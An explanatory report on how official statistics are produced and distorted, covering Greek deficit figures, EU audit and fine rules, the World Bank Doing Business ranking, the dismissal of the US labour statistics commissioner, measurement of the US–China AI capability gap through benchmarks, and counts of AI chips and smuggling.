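At the hearing on 19 September 2025, a deputy prosecutor of the Supreme Court said the 2017 court had misinterpreted the Code. He proposed annulling the conviction and ending the prosecution without a new trial (Xafa, 2025, *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*). Most of a year later, the Supreme Court annulled the conviction in decision 922/2026 because the earlier court had "wrongly interpreted and applied" the law. A column in the newspaper Ta Nea, *Τέλος σε έναν δικαστικό εφιάλτη* ("End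 of a judicial nightmare"), reported the decision on 14 September 2026 and dated it to about a month earlier. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore covered it the same day in *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026).

Xafa, a former IMF official who sympathises with Georgiou, thinks the prosecutions lasted because they suited both parties that governed Greece for most of the period. If the deficit had been exaggerated, the parties could blame austerity on foreign lenders and a disloyal statistician rather than on years of overspending. The Ta Nea column blames the political right almost entirely, but the conviction came in 2017 under a left-wing government, which fits Xafa's account better.

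The new protections worked while Georgiou was in office. He published figures that most Greek politicians disliked, and he served until August 2015. But protection from dismissal doesn't help a statistician who faces prison years later for decisions he made in office, and a successor who has watched this happen may choose the less controversial of two defensible methods. That effect is hard to measure because the choice would look like ordinary statistical judgement.

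In Greece, a minister still makes the final appointment, though from a restricted choice. In May 2026 the finance minister appointed Athanasios Katsis president of the statistical authority, ΕΛΣΤΑΤ, after an international committee of experts had proposed him, according to the authority's announcement, *Νέος Πρόεδρος της Ελληνικής Στατιστικής Αρχής* (2026). The committee had interviewed the candidates in Athens that February, according to its recommendation, which ΕΛΣΤΑΤ published.

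### Audits and fines in Europe

The member states refused to give Eurostat audit powers after the 2004 revisions, but agreed in July 2010, by which time they were lending Greece money. Eurostat can now inspect the accounts of central, regional and local government and of social security funds, including the detailed records behind them. The member state being inspected has to provide experts to help.

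Eurostat holds regular talks with every country but can demand a deeper inspection, called a "methodological visit", only where it has identified a serious risk or problem. It made one to Greece before accepting the November 2010 figures. A country with a good reputation and tidy tables is therefore less likely to get such a visit. That is reasonable given Eurostat's limited staff, but it means a country that falsifies its figures carefully could avoid one.

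Since December 2011 the Council has also been able to fine a euro country that misreports its deficit or debt, either on purpose or through serious negligence. The limit is 0.2 percent of GDP. The calculation starts from

starting amount = 5% × the larger of the errors in the deficit and the debt

and the fine then goes up or down with the seriousness of the case and the country's cooperation.

Spain was the first country the EU fined for misreporting its deficit. The regional government of Valencia had left health spending out of its accounts for years, so Spain's report of March 2012 understated the national deficit for 2011 by about €1.9 billion. The starting amount for the fine was 5 percent of that, or about €95 million. In July 2015 the Council set the fine at €18.93 million, a fifth of the starting amount, because the fault was negligence by a regional body and Spain had cooperated.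 Spain asked the EU's Court of Justice to cancel the fine and lost in 2017.

Austria's case also began in a region, the state of Salzburg, which had misreported its financial dealings and made Austria's debt look smaller than it was. Austria's statistical office knew of a possible problem by December 2012 but didn't tell Eurostat until October 2013. The Commission proposed a fine of €29.8 million, and in May 2018 the Council set it at €26.82 million.

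Fines of this size would probably not have deterred Greece. The items in its 2008 deficit that the Commission labelled deliberate came to €960 million, so the calculation of the fine would start from €48 million. Greece owed about €300 billion in 2009. If reporting a lower deficit reduces the interest rate on that debt by even a tenth of a percentage point, the government eventually saves €300 million a year.

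Fines may also discourage governments from reporting their own errors. Spain told Eurostat about Valencia's missing bills two months after the faulty report, and was punished anyway. The discount for cooperation reduces this problem, but a finance minister who finds an old error still has to weigh the certainty of an investigation against the chance that nobody will notice. The audit power seems the more useful of the two reforms because it makes unreported errors more likely to be found.

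The EU has since strengthened the other protection too. A 2015 law establishes the sole responsibility of statistical heads and requires clear rules for appointing and dismissing them. Member states also have to make "commitments on confidence in statistics". The European Commission reported on these again in June 2026 (*Έκθεση της Επιτροπής προς το Ευρωπαϊκό Κοινοβούλιο και το Συμβούλιο*, 2026).

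### The World Bank's business ranking

A single government cannot prosecute or dismiss an international organisation's staff as easily as its own statisticians, but governments own and finance the organisation. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked up to 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Politicians cared so much about the ranking that some promised voters a particular rank, and some paid the Bank for advice on reform.

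The score for each measure, such as the number of days needed to register a company, placed a country between the worst and best performance:

score = 100 × (worst − country) / (worst − best)

If the worst is 100 days and the best is half a day, a country that takes 20 days scores about 80. The Bank averaged such scores within each of ten topics, then averaged the topics. Many countries had nearly the same total, so a small change in one country's score could move it several places in the ranking.

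In 2017 a draft of the next report put China 85th, down from 78th the year before. The Bank's leaders were then negotiating with member governments for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about the ranking. The team reviewed China's data and changed the answers on starting a business, legal rights of borrowers and lenders, and taxes. China's total rose by less than one point out of 100, enough to return it to 78th.

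In the report published in October 2019, changes to Saudi Arabia's data moved it up only one place, from 63rd to 62nd, but they also put it ahead of Jordan at the top of the list of most improved economies. The same report ranked Azerbaijan 34th, when it should have been 28th on the corrected data. After staff raised concerns, the Bank found these irregularities in an internal review in 2020 and hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who was responsible.

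WilmerHale's September 2021 report attributed the changes for China to pressure from the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from Kristalina Georgieva, then chief executive, and her adviser Simeon Djankov. The investigators said the staff had also considered adding Hong Kong's data to China's, or using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores. They attributed the Saudi changes to Djankov. The Bank ended the ranking on the day it published the findings.

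Georgieva, by then head of the IMF, rejected the conclusions about her. Her lawyer said that WilmerHale had not told her she was a subject of the investigation, and that she therefore had no proper chance to respond. Shanta Devarajan, who had supervised the ranking in 2017, said Georgieva had never pressed him to change China's result. The economist Joseph Stiglitz called WilmerHale's report a "hatchet job". In October 2021 the IMF's board decided that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly, and kept her in the job.

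The dispute about Georgieva's role doesn't affect the main lesson much. The Bank's own review had already found the China figures wrong. Even if every correction had been defensible on its own, the team looked for them because China's rank was too low. A team that rechecks only the countries whose governments complain will raise those countries' scores on average, since governments don't complain about errors in their favour.

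A change of method can do the same without altering the data. Chile's rank fell sharply under the socialist president Michelle Bachelet, and in January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, said the ranking might have been unfair to her government. Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development then recalculated the ranking with a constant method, and most of the movement in Chile's rank disappeared. Romer soon withdrew the suggestion of political motives and resigned. An outside review found no manipulation, but the Bank's changes of method had still produced most of a decline that Chileans had argued about for years.

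The successor index, *Business Ready*, first appeared in October 2024 with 50 economies. It gives separate scores for regulations, public services and how well things work in practice, with no overall ranking. For some of the data, the Bank surveys companies instead of relying on local lawyers and accountants. It also publishes the detailed answers and the calculations so outsiders can reproduce the scores.

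Publishing the calculations would expose another late adjustment to a formula. It would help less against false answers, because the experts who fill in the questionnaires stay anonymous, and an outsider who doubts an answer would have to look up the local law. Dropping the overall rank may do more, since it removes the number that governments were trying to change. Newspapers can still average the scores and print a league table, but a country's president can't hold the Bank responsible for it.

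### The dismissal of the US labour statistics commissioner

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the monthly jobs figures. The president appoints its commissioner to a four-year term with the Senate's approval, but can legally remove the commissioner earlier. Until 2025, custom protected commissioners from being fired over the figures they published.

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimate for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and for June from 147,000 to 14,000, a total reduction of 258,000. Within hours President Trump ordered the dismissal of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and said, without offering evidence, that the figures were "RIGGED" to make Republicans look bad.

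The way the bureau compiles the figures makes this very unlikely. It surveys about 121,000 employers and government agencies on how many people they employ. Many answer late, so the first estimate rests on partial returns, and the bureau revises it in each of the next two months. Once a year it corrects the whole series using state unemployment insurance tax records, which cover nearly every job. William Beach, whom Trump chose to run the bureau in his first term, called the dismissal groundless and said a commissioner sees the numbers only after the staff have finished them.

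The direction of the revisions also counts against Trump's theory. The bureau's original estimates for May and June overstated job growth, which made his economy look better than it was until the bureau revised them down. Someone who wanted to hurt him would be unlikely to start that way.

Trump's adviser Kevin Hassett defended the dismissal partly with a fair complaint about the survey. Fewer than half of the employers in it were responding by 2025, compared with about 60 percent before the pandemic, and big revisions make the first estimates less useful. Replacing the commissioner doesn't get more employers to respond. More money for the survey might, but the administration was proposing to cut the bureau's budget.

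According to a commentary in Gulf Times, the dismissal threatens investors' confidence. The United States depends on foreign capital, and reliable statistics are one reason foreigners are willing to lend. An equally grave danger, in the commentary's view, is that data nobody trusts make a government less effective, as in the Soviet Union, where inflated figures hid the economy's weaknesses. Both harms could follow if the figures became unreliable, but a dismissal alone doesn't make the figures unreliable.

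So far the bureau's figures show no sign of having been made to look better. In September 2025, under its acting head, the career official William Wiatrowski, it reported that only 22,000 jobs had been added in August and revised its June figure again, to a loss of 13,000. Days later it announced that tax records implied about 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than it had estimated. The final correction, in February 2026, was almost as large.

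Trump's first choice to replace McEntarfer was E. J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report until the bureau fixed its methods. Economists from both parties objected that he was too partisan and lacked experience, and the White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September 2025. In January 2026 Trump named Brett Matsumoto, an economist at the bureau.

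The largest gap in the data since then came from a budget dispute. The bureau could not carry out its household survey during the government shutdown of October and November 2025, so it stated that it had no unemployment rate for October and left the entry blank.

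## How national AI capability figures are produced and distorted

Statistical offices compile GDP under shared rules, but no such rules exist for measuring AI capability. Companies, research groups and journalists publish most of the figures that compare countries, and each chooses its own tests. The most detailed official figures come from CAISI, the testing unit of the US Department of Commerce. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the best American models. V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its numerical settings and run it.

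CAISI had not always reported a lag. In November 2025 it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It published the results that December, with a score for each benchmark but no overall number. A lag in months is easier to quote than a set of scores, but it depends on more assumptions.

### From test scores to months

CAISI borrowed its method, item response theory, from research on school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is

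*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*), are therefore e^(θ − δ). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has odds of 1, or a 50 percent chance of succeeding.

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Accounting for difficulty lets it compare models that were given different tests, since a score of 60 percent on hard tasks may show more ability than 80 percent on easy ones. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain.

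CAISI then converts ability into points, much like chess ratings. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800. CAISI said in May that every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points multiplies them by

3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) uses a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so 460 points multiply them by 10^(460/400) ≈ 14.1. CAISI probably used the same scale in May, when it seems to have rounded the multiplier for 200 points, √10 ≈ 3.16, to 3. The better figure is therefore 14.

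On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should then succeed 93 percent of the time. If DeepSeek's chance is 10 percent, GPT-5.5's is 61 percent, and if DeepSeek's is 90 percent, GPT-5.5's is 99 percent.

A 14-fold advantage in the odds of solving each task produces a smaller gap in average scores than the ratio suggests, because most tests mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose a model's chances of solving three tasks are 2, 50 and 98 percent, an average of 50. A rival with 14 times the odds on every task has chances of about 22, 93 and 100 percent, an average of 72.

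To get from points to months, CAISI takes each country's record-setting models, meaning those better than every earlier model from that country, and fits a straight line through their scores over time. The lag is how far back along the American line one has to go to find the Chinese model's score:

lag = (American line today − Chinese model's score) / points the American line gains per month

For example, suppose the American line gains 50 points a month and has reached 1,200 when DeepSeek releases V4 Pro. Dividing the 400-point difference by 50 gives a gap of eight months. If the line gained 80 points a month, the gap would be five months.

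CAISI puts the margin of error on V4 Pro's score at 28 points, or about half a month of progress at 50 points a month. The uneven pace of progress matters more. Opus 4.6 came out in February and GPT-5.5 in April, but the 261 points between them would take over five months at that rate. As a simpler check, CAISI names GPT-5, then about eight months old, as the American model that performs most like V4 Pro.

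The lag measures how long ago American developers passed the level DeepSeek has now reached. DeepSeek could take more or less time than that to match GPT-5.5.

### Two months or eight

According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own published test results for V4 Pro put the model about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. As with the GDP of Chinese provinces, an outside office arrived at a lower figure than the party that gained from reporting a high one. The table shows CAISI's scores, in percent.

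| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (software, held out) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, held out) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
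| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |

DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and trailed it by at most five points on two more. Anyone who published only the last six rows could honestly report a lag of about two months. The first three rows account for most of the other six months of the lag.

Nothing here suggests that DeepSeek falsified its scores. CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and reproduced DeepSeek's reported result. DeepSeek's selective reporting is more like a finance minister choosing the most flattering of three permitted methods than the Greek official changing 495 to 45. Unlike the minister, however, DeepSeek had no rules to follow about which tests to publish.

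CAISI's figure has two protections that DeepSeek's lacks, one of which is its use of held-out benchmarks. PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't publish the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that CAISI used, though a few outsiders may have seen them. A model that does well only on public tests probably got some of its score by training on them.

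DeepSeek V4 Pro's results fit that explanation but don't prove it. In software engineering, the model trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public benchmark and by 16 on the private PortBench, but the two benchmarks involve different kinds of work. It also trailed by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose hacking challenges are public, so secrecy can't explain all of the pattern. V4 Pro may be worse at unfamiliar problems and at tasks with many steps.

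CAISI also committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it couldn't drop the ones where DeepSeek did well. Economists get the same protection by fixing the weights of an index before the disputed growth figure exists. But committing early doesn't stop a tester from choosing tests on which it expects its own country to win.

### The case against CAISI's number

Outsiders can't run PortBench or the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so they have to trust CAISI, an office of the American government, when it reports that American models did far better on both. CAISI promised in May to describe PortBench in detail, but a description wouldn't let anyone rerun it.

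The ARC Prize Foundation publishes its own ARC-AGI-2 scores, which provide a partial check on CAISI's. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 study of 17 benchmarks, reported them as about 69 percent for Opus 4.6 and 85 percent for GPT-5.5. CAISI gave both American models lower scores, 63 and 79 percent, though it averages the tasks differently.

The choice of domains is harder to defend as neutral. Abstract reasoning counted for a fifth of the total in May, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only one of the nine benchmarks that tested it. Two months later, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on four domains and left out abstract reasoning. The nine benchmarks also include no Chinese-language tasks, on which a former head of a Chinese government research academy says Chinese models can have an advantage. A tester in Beijing could defend a quite different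 choice of domains just as well.

Test settings can also change a score by as much as the gap it is supposed to measure. On mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. For tasks with many steps, CAISI ran every model with the same software and the same limit on how much text it could process, which is fair in one sense but may handicap a model trained to work with different software. DeepSeek's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where it was furthest behind GPT-5.5, was estimated from only some of the tasks.

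CAISI says it used the settings DeepSeek recommends and checked for configuration errors by reproducing the GPQA-Diamond score. That deals with the suspicion that CAISI deliberately ran the model badly. It is less reassuring about PortBench, because a setup that works for multiple-choice questions can still work poorly for writing software.

CAISI has also published results unfavorable to American companies. It found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, though in 2025 it had found an earlier DeepSeek model more expensive than its American equivalent.

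The best support for CAISI comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran its own hacking tests on V4 Pro. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, V4 Pro matches a closed model released five months earlier on short tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, it does worse than one released seven months earlier. AISI isn't neutral, since the UK is an American ally, but its tests are different from CAISI's. DeepSeek's two-month figure looks too short, but it is much less certain whether the right number is eight or six.

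### A near tie or most of a year

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, reports the gap between US and Chinese AI models as a percentage. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, then fell to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3 percent after DeepSeek released another model in September.

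Others use a composite index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and look up when a rival first reached the same score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The research group Epoch AI has its own index and lists its results for general ability and cybersecurity in *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models* instead measures the lag on each benchmark separately. AISI updated its cybersecurity estimate in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

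| Source | Date (2026) | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October | Scores of leading models | About 3 percent |
| Raschka | December | Composite index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | May | Composite index, open models | 4 months |
| CAISI | July | Four domains, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Undated | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
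| *How far behind are open models* | Undated | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | July | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | December | Cybersecurity, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4 months |

Experts' estimates vary as widely. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China was two to three months behind, while Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* estimates that open models have been 6 to 18 months behind throughout their history.

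Many of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. This is a proxy for comparing China with the United States, since the best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American. The proxy seems to be good, because *How far behind are open models* found almost the same lags for the period since mid-2024 when it counted only Chinese open models. But it misses any closed Chinese model that is better than the open ones.

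A percentage gap can shrink just because the tests have become too easy. If a Chinese model solves 93 percent of the tasks on an easy test, an American model with 14 times the odds of solving each task solves at most 99.5 percent, and the gap is under 7 percent. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* shows this happening over time. On one early set of tests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and the open model Llama 2 scored 39.9. By December 2024 the leaders on that set scored 95.5 and 94.1, which left little room for either to pull ahead. So the 3 percent figure doesn't contradict a lag of several months.

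Points on an index don't convert into months at a fixed rate. Epoch AI found that open models were four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed models in early 2026. It compared those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. The same 8 points can represent four months in one comparison and about eight in the other if the best closed models improved unusually fast just before Epoch measured the gap.

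The date of measurement also matters a lot. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model hadn't changed, because Raschka's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. A government can therefore choose to quote the lag in a flattering week.

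The sources also disagree about the pattern. CAISI found a shorter lag in cybersecurity than overall, while Epoch found a longer one. Bloomberg Intelligence's gap shrank by four-fifths in 2026, but AISI thinks the lag in cybersecurity "broadly held" between July and December. Epoch's general lag grew from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. A range of three to eight months seems fair for 2026, and any single number should be quoted with its test and date.

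### How the scores go wrong

Developers can accidentally train a model on a test's own tasks if those tasks appear in training text from the internet. *How far behind are open models* has the best evidence that such training, deliberate or not, affects the comparison between open and closed models. For each benchmark, it records when a closed model and an open model first passed each score threshold, usually in steps of 5 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Over about 110 such comparisons, the current lag on private benchmarks is nearly twice the lag on public ones.

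The study attributes the difference to open developers either failing to remove test tasks from their training data or training specifically to do well on the tests. Part of the difference probably has other causes. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their tasks secret, and these companies sometimes run the models badly. OpenAI had access to some of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which may have made closed models look better. Developers in both countries have a reason to train on public tests, so the practice distorts a national comparison only to the extent that one side does it more.

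Selective reporting is easier to document. DeepSeek's choice of tests is one example, and Z.ai's reporting on GLM-5.2 is another. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability lay between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai published no cybersecurity results.

Developers' own numbers aren't always inflated. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, and Artificial Analysis got 67 percent, according to *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Moonshot's results put the model about level with the leading American models. Artificial Analysis reached a similar result, scoring it 55 when the best American model had 58.

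A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish the best result. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and luck typically moves a test score by 3 points in either direction. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 4.6 points too high. In practice, the inflation would be smaller, because versions scored on the same test share some of the same luck.

A similar distortion occurs without any intent to deceive. The first model to pass a given score often does so by luck, so a country with more models tested tends to pass it sooner. *How far behind are open models* notes this bias and says it probably favours closed models, since testers usually run more of them.

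Testers can make a model look weaker than it is by not looking for the prompts and settings that suit it. AISI says its cybersecurity results probably understate open models slightly for this reason. Refusals can also lower a model's score, so when CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, it tested versions of three leading American models without the outer layer of safeguards that blocks dangerous requests. This is sensible for measuring what a model can do, but the public can't use those versions.

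The last distortion affects every figure in the table. Testers mostly measure models that developers have released, and developers finish models before they release them. As Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag between what the two countries' developers really have is

true lag = measured lag + months American developers wait − months Chinese developers wait

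If the measured lag is four months, and American developers wait three months before a release while Chinese developers wait one, the true lag is six months. Nobody outside the companies knows the waiting times, and these could change quickly if a government started to restrict releases.

### Reasons to look strong and reasons to look weak

A provincial governor in China nearly always wanted a higher growth figure. A government might want its country to look strong in AI to deter rivals, attract investment or sell its models abroad. But it might also want to look weak, so that rivals relax or don't restrict its access to advanced chips.

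CAISI's superiors clearly wanted its first DeepSeek evaluation, published in September 2025, to show American AI ahead. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and added that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, also describes CAISI as part of the effort to advance American leadership in AI. These statements don't show that anyone changed a score.

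Chinese developers have money at stake. Z.ai sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by July its market value had risen from $7 billion to about $65 billion. It was planning to raise more money in Shanghai. China's government has been less explicit than Lutnick, but the state-owned China Daily prominently reported the 3 percent figure and Zhang's figure of two to three months.

Some Americans may also have reasons to make China look strong. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put China 3 to 12 months behind and catching up fast, and urged the Commerce Department to assess major Chinese models within 72 hours of release. Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a Chinese translation of the report, argues in its editors' introduction that such claims of a threat serve to lobby for suppressing China. This is one side's accusation, and the think tank's range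 is wide enough to include most other estimates.

| Possible motive | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The US government wants American models to look strong | Documented in Lutnick's statement |
| Chinese developers want their models to look strong | Financial interest documented, effect on scores inferred |
| China's government wants Chinese models to look strong | Publicity documented, motive inferred |
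| American advocates of controls want China to look strong | Conjecture, alleged by Chinese editors |
| China's government wants to look weak to avoid controls | Conjecture |
| The US government wants to look weak so that rivals relax | Conjecture |

A government might plausibly want to look weak, since governments have acted on that wish elsewhere. Martinez found no sign of exaggerated growth in autocracies that would have lost aid by looking richer, and some observers suspect Guangdong of under-reporting its GDP. According to the article on 凤凰网, Moonshot deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro before obtaining its scores. Even if that is right, a company might weaken a model for safety or commercial reasons unrelated to export controls.

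Developers can also understate their capability much more easily than they can overstate it. Scoring well on a held-out benchmark requires a model that can do the tasks, but a developer can look weak just by keeping its best model private or releasing a weaker version, because testers can't measure a model they don't have.

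## Chips, electricity and satellite images as checks on AI capability

A developer can withhold its best model from testers, but training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which somebody has to make, ship, house and cool. Computing power is therefore AI's closest equivalent to night lights. Much of the evidence about it also comes from outsiders, such as chipmakers, foreign customs officers and satellite companies.

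Chips differ in speed, so researchers count them in H100-equivalents, named after a chip from the American company Nvidia:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × top speed of one chip / top speed of an H100

Speed here means simple (8-bit) calculations per second. Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, and the Ascend 910C from the Chinese company Huawei counts as about 0.76.

### Counting chips

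Nvidia reports its revenue from AI chips every quarter. According to its *Methodology* for Nvidia's sales, Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, mostly using the company's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price to estimate how many chips were sold. Suppose Nvidia earned $24 billion from one model. An estimated price of $30,000 gives 800,000 chips, but if the real price was $27,000, Nvidia sold about 889,000. Nvidia can't easily fake the revenue because investors could sue over a false figure, so most of the error comes from the estimated prices and the split among models.

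Huawei publishes no comparable figure, so estimates of its sales depend on analysts who study its suppliers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, a total of 1.3 million. Epoch AI's count for the two main Ascend models had reached 1.5 million by March 2026. The two counts are consistent, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch's estimates draw on outside analysts (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*). As a better check, Epoch calculates how much memory and packaging its estimated chips would have needed and compares this with estimates of what suppliers produced (Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*).

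Customs records help show where the chips went. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. Chinese production won't close that gap soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia.

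### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so traders smuggle them. Counterpart data provide one sign of this. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smugglers have less reason to deceive Chinese customs than Malaysian customs, because selling restricted chips is legal inside China.

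The gap could also have innocent causes. A server that travels through Hong Kong may count as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's records and as an import from Malaysia in China's. The comparison also misses smuggling when traders lie to customs in both countries. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers falsely declared as electrical components. If both customs offices accept such a description, neither will record a server.

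Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total amount of smuggling in two ways. One starts with allegations in indictments and news reports. In simplified form,

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China / share of smuggling detected

If 150,000 H100-equivalents of the allegedly smuggled chips really reached China, the total smuggled depends on what share of smuggling investigators and journalists detect. The total is 1.5 million if they detect 10 percent, 600,000 if they detect 25 percent, and about 190,000 if they detect 80 percent. Epoch considers that whole range plausible.

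The other method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The table includes two other estimates that Epoch discusses, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
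| CNAS (number of chips) | 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk (H100-equivalents) | To end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch, from allegations (H100-equivalents) | To end of 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch, from sellers (H100-equivalents) | To end of 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch, combined (H100-equivalents) | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

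The estimates overlap, but they aren't independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch also took its ranges for sellers in 2024 from CNAS.

Two disputed cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. In the first, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through another company, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. In the second, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could find the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. About 50,000 are therefore unaccounted for, and Epoch allows for the possibility that none of them are in China.

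The dispute grew in late 2026 after reports linked Chinese imports of restricted chips to companies in Malaysia and Singapore. On 16 November the US government began requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. The research group C4ADS (2026) traced diverted chips through six months of government records and thinks its count almost certainly understates the problem.

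Even so, smuggling changes the national comparison only moderately. Epoch's figures imply that at the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, out of about 22 million worldwide. Adding the lowest combined estimate for smuggling brings China's share of the world total to 7 percent, and adding the highest brings it to 13 percent.

A count of chips in China can differ a lot from what Chinese developers can use. Crawford (2026), in *Where Are the Chips Now?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in. An H200 has the same top speed as an H100, so this stockpile is almost as large as Epoch's estimate of all smuggled chips. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which is generally legal. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South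 China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or roughly half of the capacity in China at the end of 2025.

### From cooling towers to chips

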